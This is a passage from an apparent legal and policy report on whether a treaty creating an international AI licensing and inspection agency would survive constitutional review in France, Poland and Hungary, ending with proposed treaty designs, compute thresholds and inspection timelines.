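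Paragraph 37 covers a state whose system has broken down, leaving no competent authority available to carry out a request. The Council also accepted that the ICC's judges can then authorise the prosecutor to investigate without the state's cooperation.

The Council found the conflict in paragraph 38. The statute also let the prosecutor take witness statements and examine public places without French authorities present, even when the French system was working normally. The prosecutor could not use force, but the Council still held that this power was liable to infringe the essential conditions of sovereignty "in the absence of special circumstances", an exception it did not define.

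The English translation, *98-408 DC* (1999), wrongly describes the prosecutor in this passage as acting alone "even where the national legal system is unavailable". The French text refers to cases outside that situation, as the Council's own *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999* confirms. The translation also omits sovereignty from the general test. The 2021 survey relied on the translation and wrongly concluded that the Council had changed the formula for this treaty.

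The rule behind paragraph 38 dates from 1980, when the Constitutional Council held, in a case about legal assistance between France and Germany, that national sovereignty allows only French judicial authorities to carry out such acts in France. The ICC decision shows that the rule applies to international bodies as well as foreign states, and that investigators cannot act without French officials present even if they use no compulsion.

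### Foreign police under the Schengen convention

The Council had been more lenient in 1991. The Schengen convention let police officers from neighbouring countries follow suspects into France, in some cases without prior permission. In *Loi autorisant l'approbation de la convention d'application de l'accord de Schengen* (1991), the Council upheld this arrangement because the officers' powers were limited.

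Officers keeping a suspect under observation normally needed France's prior consent. In urgent cases they could cross the border without it, but had to stop as soon as France asked, and after five hours at the latest. Officers in pursuit could enter only if they were chasing someone caught committing a particularly serious offence or someone who had escaped from custody. They could not apprehend the person or enter homes or places closed to the public. The Council therefore concluded that the procedure was "neither general nor discretionary" and did not transfer sovereignty.

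The two decisions are compatible if the difference lies in how much the investigators could choose. A police officer in pursuit continues something that began across the border, usually within minutes, and France can take over. The ICC's prosecutor could decide whom to question in France and when. This explanation is an inference, because the Council did not compare the two cases in 1999.

### One sentence in the constitution

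The government told the National Assembly that it wanted to ratify the ICC's statute as quickly as possible. It proposed a single new article, 53-2, instead of rewriting the articles on presidential and parliamentary immunity and adding exceptions for amnesties and investigations. The National Assembly approved the new article on 6 April 1999 in its *Projet de loi constitutionnelle* (1999). The article lets the Republic recognise the ICC's jurisdiction "under the conditions provided for by the treaty signed on 18 July 1998". This resolved all three conflicts, and France ratified the statute in June 2000.

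The 2021 survey describes it as somewhat hypocritical to call a constitution supreme while amending it whenever a treaty requires. But the amendment procedure makes politicians acknowledge the conflict openly and approve the change by a larger majority than an ordinary statute needs. They can also refuse, as the Senate did with the languages charter.

Article 53-2 refers to a treaty signed on a particular date, which limits its use as a template for an agency meant to change with technology. A similar article for the example agency would cover the council's power to move the threshold, because the original treaty includes that power. It probably would not cover a later protocol that let the agency license the use of finished models, just as the Maastricht amendment did not cover the powers added at Amsterdam.

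### Treaties that France cannot leave

In October 2005 the Council reviewed two treaties abolishing the death penalty, which France had ended in 1981. Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights banned it in all circumstances. The Second Optional Protocol to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights let states keep it for the most serious military crimes committed in wartime, if they made a reservation when ratifying. Only the UN protocol failed the review, although it demanded less of its members.

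The difference was that a state can denounce the European protocol under the Convention's rules, with six months' notice after an initial five years, whereas the UN protocol has no such clause. The Council held that an irrevocable commitment in a field inherent in national sovereignty infringes the essential conditions for exercising that sovereignty. It objected that the UN protocol would bind France even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence. *Rapport relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort* (Badinter, 2007) reproduces the decision in full.

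Senator Robert Badinter, who had carried abolition through parliament as justice minister, considered in his report whether France could rely on the implied right of withdrawal that general treaty law sometimes recognises. The UN's Human Rights Committee had ruled this out in 1997, because the drafters had deliberately omitted an exit clause and the covenant codifies universal rights. France therefore had to amend its constitution. The amendment wrote the ban itself into a new Article 66-1, "No one shall be sentenced to death", and did not mention the protocol.

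A treaty without an exit clause can still pass review. Opponents of the Schengen convention had also complained that it had none, and the Council upheld it. The 2021 survey notes an apparent contradiction between the decisions. They are easier to reconcile if a treaty that doesn't mention exit is treated differently from one that clearly rules it out, but a drafter has little reason to test this.

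Even a fairly slow exit seems to be enough, since France could not have left the European protocol for at least five and a half years. A two-year notice period in an AI treaty should therefore pass. A treaty that made its limits on AI permanent would raise the same objection as the UN protocol, especially if it restricted military systems that France might want in an emergency.

### The trade agreement with Canada

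The Council found no conflict between the Constitution and CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada that also came before the German court. More than sixty members of the National Assembly had referred it, objecting to its investment tribunal, joint committee and exit terms, among other things.

The tribunal would hear claims by Canadian investors against France. In *Decision no. 2017-749 DC of 31 July 2017* (2017), the Council stressed that the tribunal could award only money or the return of property, and could not annul a French decision or suspend a French measure. French law would govern the enforcement of awards in France, and investors could choose to sue in the French courts instead. An appeals board for the example agency would need more power than the tribunal, but it would interfere less with French authority because it would review the agency's decisions rather than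 the French state's.

The Constitutional Council accepted the joint committee because the committee makes its decisions by mutual consent, and because the EU governments had promised to act by common accord on matters within the member states' own powers. The example agency has neither safeguard, since a two-thirds majority of its council can bind France against its will.

Either side could end CETA with 180 days' notice, although its protection for existing investments would continue for another twenty years. The Council did not think this made the commitment irrevocable, and added that the agreement did not concern a field inherent in national sovereignty.

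### A separate test for EU law

The Council applied this full test only to the parts of CETA that involved the member states' powers. Where the EU had exclusive power, the Council checked only whether the agreement called into question a rule or principle inherent in France's constitutional identity. France had already accepted those EU powers by amending its constitution, and EU courts check whether such agreements comply with EU law.

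The Revue politique et parlementaire traces this narrower test to a 2006 decision on copyright. The Council uses it for French statutes that merely carry out precise and unconditional EU rules. The Council first named a principle that meets the test fifteen years later, in a case about Air France. *Ce général qui n'en est pas un* (2022) calls the case remarkable partly because it was the first to name one.

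EU law requires airlines to take back foreign passengers whom a state refuses to admit, and France could fine an airline up to €30,000 for failing to do so. Air France argued that this forced its staff to restrain unwilling passengers and so turned a private company into a police force. In *Decision no. 2021-940 QPC of 15 October 2021* (2021), the Council agreed that the state may not delegate general police powers involving the use of public force to private parties. It derived this ban from Article 12 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, under which public force exists for the benefit of all, and declared the ban part of France's constitutional identity.

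Air France still lost, because it only had to transport the passengers, while the police remained responsible for guarding and restraining them. Its other arguments failed at an earlier stage because they relied on principles that EU law also protects, such as personal responsibility. Under this test, a principle counts as part of French identity only if EU law offers no equivalent protection.

The example agency would face the full test because it is outside the EU. If the EU later adopted the agency's rules in a regulation, the Constitutional Council would review French statutes implementing that regulation only under the narrower test. Either way, the Air France principle would be an obstacle to hiring a private security firm to force its way into a data centre. It would not stop the agency from employing private technical experts who had no power to compel anyone.

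### Arriving unannounced at a data centre

Suppose the example agency suspects that a company is hiding an undeclared training run in a data centre near Marseille, and wants to inspect the site without warning. Under paragraph 36, the agency could notify a French authority, whose officials would accompany the inspectors and give any orders under French law, much as escort groups do for chemical weapons inspectors in Germany. Nobody would have to warn the company, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

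The weak point would be the French state, which might tip off a national champion or send its officials too late. The treaty could require an escort within a few hours and treat a refusal as a breach. But the treaty could not safely let inspectors enter alone after a refusal, because paragraph 37 covers only unavailable authorities, not unwilling ones. The Council did let the ICC take over cases from an unwilling state, but a trial in The Hague does not involve foreign officials acting alone in a French building.

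Inspections without French officials present would probably conflict with paragraph 38, even if the operator let the inspectors in. The Council objected to unaccompanied visits even to public places, and a data centre is closed to the public. Earlier, when the Council approved police pursuits under Schengen, it also relied on the fact that the pursuing officers were banned from entering places closed to the public.

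The government could argue that paragraph 38 concerns criminal investigations, whereas the agency only checks compliance with a licence. It could also claim special circumstances, because a company can delete the traces of a training run in minutes. The second argument would be stronger if the treaty allowed solo visits only in defined emergencies and let France end them at any time, as the Schengen convention did for observation. No French decision has addressed either argument, so if the treaty depended on them, France would need to amend its constitution to be safe.

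Remote inspection might avoid paragraph 38, which concerns acts on French territory. An inspector reading a data centre's logs from abroad would not enter France, but the Council might decide that the evidence was still in France. The drafters could reduce that risk by having French law require the company to send its readings to a French regulator, which would automatically pass them to the agency.

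## Passing review in Poland and Hungary

Poland and Hungary review new treaties much as Germany does, and their constitutional courts took many of their ideas from German judgments. But in both countries, the more serious threat to a treaty has come after ratification. Between 2016 and 2022, politicians and officials who objected to European decisions sought these courts' support, after the governing parties had filled many of the seats with their own nominees.

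### Article 90 and the early Polish cases

Article 90 of Poland's 1997 constitution lets the state delegate powers of its authorities to an international organisation or institution "in relation to certain matters". It covers the EU and other international bodies alike, so it would apply to the example agency. Each chamber of parliament must consent by a two-thirds vote, with at least half its members present. If every member voted, that would take 307 of the 460 deputies in the Sejm, the lower chamber, and 67 of the 100 senators. The Sejm can choose a referendum instead, which is binding only if more than half the electorate takes part. Poland approved EU membership by referendum in 2003, with a turnout of about 59% and 77% in favour.

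This harder vote is necessary only if a treaty delegates powers. In case K 33/12 (2013), the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an ordinary majority in parliament was enough to approve the EU treaty amendment that cleared the way for the European Stability Mechanism, because the amendment gave the EU no new powers. Parliament could probably approve an AI treaty the same way if the treaty left licensing to a Polish authority.

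The tribunal explained the limits of Article 90 in May 2005, when it ruled on a challenge by groups of deputies to the treaty on Poland's accession to the EU (K 18/04). It upheld the treaty but interpreted "certain matters" to forbid transferring all the powers of a state body, all powers in a given field, or the powers at the core of a body's work. It also held that EU law could not override the Polish constitution. If the two could not be reconciled, Poland would have to amend its constitution, seek a change in EU law or leave the EU. The judges cited the German Maastricht judgment in support.

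In November 2010 the tribunal also upheld the Lisbon Treaty (K 32/09), which members of parliament had challenged. This time it adopted the German idea of constitutional identity and held that Poland could not transfer decisions on the constitution's basic principles, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Nor could Poland let an organisation amend the constitution or decide the extent of its own powers. Like the German court, the tribunal approved the treaty under review and warned only about future ones.

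### Hungary's missing clause for bodies outside the EU

Article E of the Fundamental Law, Hungary's constitution since 2012, allows the country to exercise some of its powers jointly with other member states through the EU's institutions. Parliament must approve any treaty that provides for this by two thirds of all its members, or 133 of 199. Article Q commits Hungary to keeping its law consistent with its international obligations, but does not mention transferring powers. Hungary therefore has no counterpart to Article 24(1) of the German Basic Law, which allows sovereign powers to be transferred to international organisations in general.

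This gap stopped Hungary from joining the Unified Patent Court. The government had signed the agreement and asked the Constitutional Court to interpret Article E. In June 2018 the court ruled, in decision 9/2018, that Hungary could not ratify the agreement without amending its constitution. The agreement would have transferred a whole class of private disputes from Hungarian courts to an institution that the EU's founding treaties do not mention, and the judgments would no longer have been subject to Hungarian constitutional review. Hungary had still not ratified the agreement when the patent court opened in 2023.

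The example agency would have an even weaker basis in Article E, since it has no connection with the EU. The government could argue that the 2018 decision concerned judicial power, whereas licensing is administrative. It could also point to the European Patent Office, whose patents take effect in Hungary, although Hungary joined that system in 2003 under an earlier constitution. Amending the Fundamental Law would be safer, and it requires the same 133 votes as a treaty under Article E.

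### Poland's rulings against the European courts

The dispute over Poland's constitutional tribunal began with the parliamentary election of October 2015, which the right-wing party Law and Justice won. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*, recounts how the outgoing parliament had rushed through the election of five judges. The new parliament refused to recognise them and elected five others, whom the president swore in. The tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been lawfully elected, so only two of the replacements could stand, but Law and Justice did not accept the ruling. Its nominees gained control of the tribunal as more seats fell vacant, and one of them, Julia Przyłębska, became the tribunal's president at the end of 2016.

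The government then changed how Poland appointed and disciplined ordinary judges. When European courts objected, the tribunal issued four rulings.

| Ruling | Who asked | What the tribunal held |
|---|---|---|
| P 7/20, 14 July 2021 | The Supreme Court's disciplinary chamber, a day after the EU's Court of Justice had ordered Poland to suspend its work on judges' cases | The Court of Justice exceeds the EU's powers when it issues interim orders on the organisation of Polish courts, and such orders do not take precedence in Poland |
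| K 3/21, 7 October 2021 | Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki | The EU treaties conflict with the constitution if they let EU institutions act beyond their powers, or let Polish judges bypass the constitution or review the appointment of other judges |
| K 6/21, 24 November 2021 | Zbigniew Ziobro, justice minister and prosecutor general | The right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights does not apply to proceedings before the tribunal, and the Strasbourg court may not review the election of its judges |
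| K 7/21, 10 March 2022 | Ziobro | The Strasbourg court may not use that right to assess Poland's rules on appointing judges |

The third ruling was a response to a case brought by Xero Flor, a company that grew lawn turf. The company had sought full compensation for damage by wild animals and challenged the Polish rules that limited such compensation. A panel of the tribunal that included one of the disputed judges ended the case in 2017. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court held that this panel was not a "tribunal established by law". Ziobro then asked the tribunal, in effect, to declare that the Strasbourg court had no authority over it.

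The rulings did not release Poland from its obligations. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for not complying with an order to suspend the disciplinary chamber and other contested rules. Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) calls the fine a record and says the EU also froze money from its cohesion and recovery funds. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022. In December 2021, after the first of the two rulings on the Convention, the Council of Europe's secretary general opened a formal inquiry. The Strasbourg court continued to decide Polish cases.

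### Hungary's rulings on migration

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, had a two-thirds majority in parliament for most of the years after 2010. It used that majority to change how parliament nominated judges to the Constitutional Court and to enlarge the court from eleven members to fifteen. The court's main rulings on the EU concerned asylum.

Hungary's Constitutional Court issued Decision 22/2016 in response to a question from the ombudsman, the official who monitors fundamental rights. In 2015 the EU had decided to distribute asylum seekers among its members, and Hungary's share was 1,294. The government held a referendum against the scheme in October 2016, but too few people cast valid votes for the result to count. In November a constitutional amendment on the same subject fell two votes short. The court issued its decision about three weeks later, declaring that it could review whether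 the joint exercise of powers through the EU violated human dignity, other fundamental rights, Hungary's sovereignty or its constitutional identity. It based this identity on Hungary's "historical constitution", a term for the country's older constitutional traditions. The court did not assess the EU scheme. Hungary relocated nobody under it, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had breached its obligations.

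The Hungarian government asked for decision 2/2019 after the European Commission opened proceedings over a 2018 law that made some forms of help for asylum seekers a crime. The Hungarian court held that its interpretation of the Fundamental Law binds everyone and that no other body's interpretation can displace it, though it also sought to read the Fundamental Law consistently with EU law where possible. It added that people who reach Hungary through a safe country have no constitutional right to asylum there. The Commission continued its case and won in November 2021.

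A month later, Hungary's Constitutional Court issued decision 32/2021. The Court of Justice had found that Hungary unlawfully removed migrants to a strip of land at the Serbian border, and the justice minister, Judit Varga, asked whether the constitution allowed Hungary to comply with that judgment. The Constitutional Court refused to review the judgment or the primacy of EU law. But it held that if the EU does not exercise a shared power effectively, Hungary may exercise that power itself until the EU does. It did not decide whether the EU was failing to do so in asylum policy. The government continued the removals, and in June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply.

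### The German doctrine followed or abused

Morawiecki defended the Polish rulings before the European Parliament in October 2021 by arguing that courts in several other member states had also refused to give EU law unlimited primacy. German case law gave his argument some support. The German Constitutional Court had rejected a judgment of the Court of Justice in the PSPP case seventeen months earlier, and the Polish tribunal's claim that the EU has only the powers its members gave it was standard doctrine at the German court.

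Critics think the resemblance is superficial. Gábor Halmai, a Hungarian constitutional scholar, called decision 22/2016 an abuse of constitutional identity, because the court gave the government what it had failed to get from the referendum and parliament. R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech blame the doctrine as well as its users. They argue that once respectable courts claim a right to disregard EU law, governments that control their courts can claim it too, so nobody should have it.

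Others have tried to distinguish proper uses of constitutional identity from improper ones. Julian Scholtes, in a 2023 book, examines how a claim of constitutional identity arose, whether its content is compatible with constitutional democracy, and how the state uses it towards its European partners. In practice, critics usually ask whether the court was independent, who brought the case, and whether the court first tried to settle the conflict with the other court.

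Doubts about the tribunal's independence seriously weaken the Polish rulings of 2021 and 2022, because unlawfully elected judges sat on it. These doubts do not apply to the judgments of 2005 and 2010. Hungary is harder to assess because parliament elected the judges by the majority the constitution required, but for years a single party held that majority and did not need anyone else's agreement.

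The applicant's identity can indicate the motive for a case, but it can also mislead. The German challenges came mostly from voters, companies and opposition parties who wanted to restrain their own government, while Morawiecki, Ziobro and Varga represented governments that wanted to escape rulings against them. But governments sometimes have honest reasons to ask for review. Hungary asked about the patent court treaty before ratifying it, when a negative answer would harm nobody's rights under the treaty.

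The clearest difference between the cases is whether the national court attempted dialogue with the Court of Justice. The German court referred questions to it before the PSPP ruling, and the central bank could fix the defect by giving better reasons. Poland's tribunal referred no questions and issued P 7/20 one day before the Court of Justice gave its final judgment on the disciplinary system. In K 3/21 it found fault with the treaties themselves, so EU institutions could do little to resolve the conflict short of giving up their supervision of Polish judges.

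On this evidence, the early Polish judgments followed the German doctrine, while the later ones mainly borrowed its language. The German court wanted an independent central bank to account for its decisions, whereas the Polish rulings shielded judicial appointments from scrutiny. The text of the Hungarian decisions is closer to the German model. Decision 32/2021 was even more cautious than the PSPP ruling, since it did not challenge the European judgment. If there was abuse, it lay more in how the government obtained and used these decisions than in their wording.

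### The Court of Justice's judgment on the tribunal

The Commission sued Poland over the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings of July and October 2021. Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, called the rulings "an unprecedented revolt", according to IEU Monitoring's *EU Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-448/23* (2025). The Court ruled against Poland on 18 December 2025. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025) found that the tribunal had infringed several fundamental principles of EU law, and that it was not an independent and impartial tribunal because of serious irregularities in the appointment of three of its judges and its president.

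*ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) summarises the first part of the judgment as holding that national constitutional courts cannot override the primacy of EU law by relying on constitutional identity or through ultra vires review. This rule has consequences far beyond Poland. It has no exception for independent courts that use these doctrines in good faith, so it also contradicts the German court's position. The Court of Justice thus sided with those who reject the doctrine altogether, and it did not need a test for abuse.

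The finding on independence is more specific to Poland. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that a former Law and Justice prime minister condemned the judgment as a "usurpation" of power. The Strasbourg court, which belongs to a different organisation, had already reached a similar conclusion in the Xero Flor case. This helps answer the fair objection that the Court of Justice was ruling on a body that had challenged the Court's authority.

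The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski told Courthouse News that the finding weakens the authority of the tribunal's past rulings. But the finding did not remove any judge. Przemysław Rosati, the head of Poland's bar council, warned in XYZ's *ECJ ruling* that Poland could face financial penalties if it did not comply.

### The two courts in late 2026

Elections have since replaced both governments, but only Hungary's new government won enough power to change the constitution.

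In Poland, a coalition under Donald Tusk took office in 2023. It refused to publish the tribunal's rulings and planned to reform the tribunal by statute. According to Review of Democracy, reform by statute became impossible in 2025, when Karol Nawrocki won the presidency with Law and Justice's backing and could veto it. From March 2026 parliament elected eight new judges. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of them, and those five took their oaths without him.

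On 30 October 2026 the eight took control of the tribunal. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, for a month. Nawrocki broke off a trip to Senegal and pushed his way into the building that night. The judges then held a general assembly, which requires two thirds of the tribunal's members. That would normally be ten of the fifteen, but only eight attended, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Their supporters counted only twelve members, excluding the two suspended leaders and a judge whose election they consider unlawful, so eight were enough.

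In a resolution on 18 November, the Supreme Court sided with the president. It held that a valid ruling requires judges who have taken the oath in the president's presence, and that rulings take effect even if the government does not publish them. The government has left 85 unpublished, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The justice minister replied that the resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it. A week later the government-backed judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to twelve months, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026), but he still claims to be in charge.

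Przybylski (2026), in *How Poland's Judges Have Closed Nawrocki's Road to Snap Elections*, described the takeover as a "self-repair" backed by four former tribunal presidents, and expected it to last. Szczerbiak feared a lasting legal dualism, in which people accept a court's authority only if they support the politicians behind it. The Supreme Court's resolution, issued after both had written, makes Szczerbiak's fear look better founded, because each side can now cite its own judges.

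Hungary's change was quicker and more orderly. Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority. In July it amended the Fundamental Law to make constitutional judges retire at 70. The amendment ended the terms of the court's president, Péter Polt, and three other judges on 1 September (Kovács 2026, *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*). The court's members will again elect their own president, and new judges will serve nine years instead of twelve.

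According to infoGyőr (2026), parliament elected one new judge in July and five more on 15 September, each of the five by 137 votes to 6. Tisza had nominated all six. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported criticism that the July election was rushed and resembled former prime minister Viktor Orbán's methods. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Orbán's government for suddenly lowering the retirement age of ordinary judges. Tisza can answer that the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges existed until Fidesz abolished it after 2010. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considers the removals perilous but necessary.

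The new Hungarian judges may well be friendlier to international bodies, but they owe their seats to one party. The renewed court is not known to have abandoned the decisions of 2016 to 2021.

### Relying on Polish or Hungarian membership

None of these rulings ended a treaty. Poland and Hungary remained bound under international law, but for years they did not fully perform obligations that European courts had confirmed. The EU imposed daily fines and withheld funds, but the governments still did not fully comply while they were in office. The example agency could not fine members or withhold funds from them. If a Polish or Hungarian government let its leading developer train without a licence and obtained a ruling in support, the other members would have little more than diplomacy and the threat of ending the treaty.

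In Poland, a favourable constitutional ruling would currently offer little reassurance. If the eight government-backed judges upheld the AI treaty, the president, who must ratify it, could treat their decision as void, and so could a judge in a later licence dispute. If Święczkowski's side ruled against the treaty, the government could refuse to publish the ruling. Presidents can also delay ratification without any ruling. Parliament approved the Lisbon Treaty in April 2008, but President Lech Kaczyński did not ratify it until October 2009.

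The vote in parliament would be better evidence of Poland's commitment. Law and Justice won 194 of the 460 seats in the Sejm in 2023, so if everyone votes, no treaty can win a two-thirds majority there without some of the party's deputies. A treaty that passed under Article 90 would probably have support from both Law and Justice and its opponents, which would make it more likely to survive a change of government.

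In Hungary, by contrast, a single party can now amend the constitution and approve the treaty within weeks, but a later government with an equally large majority could undo both just as quickly. Ratification also does not ensure that a treaty takes effect in Hungarian law. Hungary ratified the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2001 but had not made it part of domestic law when it announced its withdrawal in April 2025. Before relying on Hungary's membership of the agency, other states should check that parliament has promulgated the treaty, because otherwise Hungarian officials might have no legal basis for enforcing a licence refusal.

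## Drafting an AI agency treaty that can survive review

The number of constitutional obstacles an AI treaty faces depends mainly on who deals with the AI companies. The treaty can leave that work to national regulators, let the agency take part in it, or give it entirely to the agency. Any assessment of how these designs would fare is an inference from decided cases.

### Three designs

In the first design, the agency certifies countries instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a body. Each country passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator, and the agency checks both against international minimum standards. The paper suggests, for example, that countries license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Members refuse to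 import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and they can refuse to export chips to those countries. Similarly, in civil aviation, the UN's aviation agency sets standards for pilots' licences and national authorities issue them.

The second design also leaves licensing to national authorities, but gives the agency the right to advise them on each application before they decide. Its inspectors can also visit data centres with national officials, though only those officials can give orders.

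The third design is the example agency in its strongest form. It issues the licences itself, and its inspectors enter on their own authority.

In the table, "pass" means the design probably meets the test without changes, "safeguard" means it needs the addition named, and "amend" means the state would probably have to change its constitution. The first seven tests are German.

| Test | 1. Agency certifies regulators | 2. National licences, escorted inspections | 3. Agency licenses and inspects |
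|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Pass: no agency act binds a company (*Eurocontrol I*) | Safeguard: the regulator can reject the advice (*Eurocontrol I*) | Safeguard: parliament consents by statute (*Eurocontrol I*) |
| Majority | Pass: German courts keep their jurisdiction (patent court, 2020) | Pass: as in design 1 (patent court, 2020) | Safeguard: no close EU ties, or 420 votes (patent court, 2020) |
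| Mandate | Pass: standards can develop within the treaty's purpose (NATO, 2001) | Safeguard: national law adopts each new threshold (Maastricht, 1993) | Safeguard: the treaty sets the threshold's purpose and minimum (Maastricht, 1993) |
| Core functions | Pass: civilian AI only (Lisbon, 2009) | Safeguard: the armed forces escort visits to their sites (Lisbon, 2009) | Safeguard: military exemption, national criminal law (Lisbon, 2009) |
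| Expert accountability | Pass: a minister answers for the regulator (banking union, 2019) | Pass: as in design 1 (banking union, 2019) | Safeguard: written reasons and reports to parliaments (PSPP, 2020) |
| Money | Safeguard: cap on contributions (ESM, 2012) | Safeguard: cap on contributions (ESM, 2012) | Safeguard: caps on contributions and compensation (ESM, 2012) |
| Rights | Pass: companies can sue the regulator at home (*Eurocontrol I*) | Safeguard: a judge authorises searches (dry-cleaning case, 1971) | Safeguard: independent appeals board (European Patent Office, 2022) |
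| Italy | Pass: Italian courts stay open (Judgment 238/2014) | Pass: as in design 1 (Judgment 238/2014) | Safeguard: an appeal that can overturn a refusal (*Fragd*) |
| France | Pass: France chooses the legal means (fiscal treaty, 2012) | Pass: French officials carry out the measures (ICC, 1999) | Amend: inspectors act alone (ICC, 1999) |
| Poland | Pass: ordinary majority (K 33/12) | Pass: ordinary majority (K 33/12) | Safeguard: two thirds in each chamber, or a referendum (K 18/04) |
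| Hungary | Pass: no transfer (decision 9/2018) | Pass: no transfer (decision 9/2018) | Amend: no clause covers bodies outside the EU (decision 9/2018) |

Certification fares best under review because companies deal only with their own state. Trager and colleagues note that it does not require a treaty to grant the agency specific authority, since countries would follow the standards in order to keep trading. A court would probably not treat this economic pressure alone as a transfer of powers, because the Bundestag could still accept the lost trade and German officials would have no duty to apply the agency's decision to anyone. A sceptic could reply that a country about to lose access to the American market has no real choice. The German missile decision of 1984 gives this reply some support, because it accepted that a transfer can occur even if an organisation cannot bind individuals.

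However, EU members could not operate this design on their own. The EU decides on import restrictions, and the European Commission already supervises general-purpose models, so the agency would have to certify the EU as well as its member states.

The main weakness of certification is practical, since the agency would learn whether a country's regulator generally does its job but might never see a particular training run. Trager and colleagues would let the agency monitor companies, normally at the request of the companies' home state. They chose this approach partly because they think an international body that examined the most advanced developers would probably spread those developers' technical secrets.

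They also leave open whether the agency should be a UN body, a partnership with companies or a private non-profit organisation. A private body could certify countries, but it probably could not issue licences in Germany, because Article 24(1) allows transfers only to international organisations that states have created.

The second design gives the other members more assurance, since outsiders see both the application and the data centre, and it still avoids the need for constitutional amendments. A government could protect its leading developer by rejecting the agency's advice. The treaty could discourage this by requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting other members respond with the export controls from the first design. Those controls should not be automatic, or a court might doubt that the regulator was free to disagree. The second design seems the best starting point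 for a European drafter, and the clauses proposed here are written for it.

### The mandate and the threshold

The mandate should state what the agency may object to. For example, it could advise against a training run only if the resulting model might escape human control or help someone cause mass harm by biological, cyber or military means. Stauffacher, whose plan covers roughly these risks, warns that the threshold should not be used for broader regulation. A closed list of these risks also lets parliament foresee what the agency may do, as the Maastricht judgment requires.

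The drawback is that the agency could not act on an unlisted danger. Adding a danger to the list would require a protocol and new approval by each parliament. Germany needed about ten months to pass its second act on the patent court, although the text had not changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a protocol could easily take effect a model generation too late.

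The threshold has to move faster than that. Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement flexible by limiting how many parties must agree to a change. A constitutional court would accept quick changes more readily if the treaty limited their size. The drafters could let the council lower the threshold by a two-thirds vote, but never below a floor that starts at 10^26 operations when the treaty takes effect and is divided by three each year. The floor would be about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. This follows the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, and members of parliament could calculate in advance how far the rule can reach.

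In the second design, each state would then put the new figure into its own law. The German approval act could authorise a ministry to do this by ordinance, within the limits set by the formula, as German law does for technical changes to the chemical weapons lists.

The formula would fail if progress were much faster than expected. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold in a year, models trained with 10^25 operations would be as capable as those the Bundestag had wanted to cover, but the council could lower the threshold only to 3.3 × 10^25. The treaty could reduce this gap by letting the council lower the threshold for declarations further than the one for licences. Developers would then have to report training runs that fell between the two thresholds, but wouldn't need permission for them.

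### An inspection within 48 hours

Suppose a data centre near Frankfurt uses far more electricity than its declared work can explain. The treaty requires Germany to give the agency access within 48 hours of the alert. The following times are illustrative.

| Step | Hours | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency records its evidence and reasons | 4 | A court can review the decision later |
| Inspectors travel while German officials assemble an escort | 12 | Orders come from German authorities |
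| A judge decides whether to authorise a search | 6 | The constitution protects business premises |
| The company and the escort leader agree on access to sensitive areas | 12 | The developer keeps its trade secrets |

These steps take 34 hours and leave 14 in reserve. Inspectors who could enter alone might need only the 12 hours that *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests as the limit for traveling from an international airport to a large chip cluster. The safeguards therefore add about 22 hours.

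A company could not complete a large training run in 48 hours. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 29 days. But the company could delete its logs or move a finished model elsewhere within minutes.

The treaty should therefore secure the evidence before anyone raises an alarm. National law could require large data centres to send a continuous, tamper-evident record of their activity to the national regulator, which would share it with the agency. If that record is reliable, starting an inspection 22 hours later would lose much less evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to each other.

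The safeguards also make the outcome less certain. An official might warn the company, or the judge might find the evidence too thin and refuse the search. If the judge refuses, the treaty should require Germany to resolve the suspicion in another way, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If Germany simply misses the deadline, the agency should report this to all members, who could then restrict chip exports.

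### Stopping a run in an emergency

The example agency cannot stop a run it has licensed, and many drafters will want to add that power. European courts would be more likely to accept a short pause that a national authority orders than the open-ended pause in the *Tentative Draft*.

Under such a clause, the agency would send an urgent request to the state, whose regulator would have 12 hours to order the pause or refuse in writing. The pause would last 14 days. The regulator could extend it by up to 30 days at a time, giving new reasons for each extension, in line with the PSPP ruling. The company could go to a national court at once, but the run would stay paused unless the court decided otherwise.

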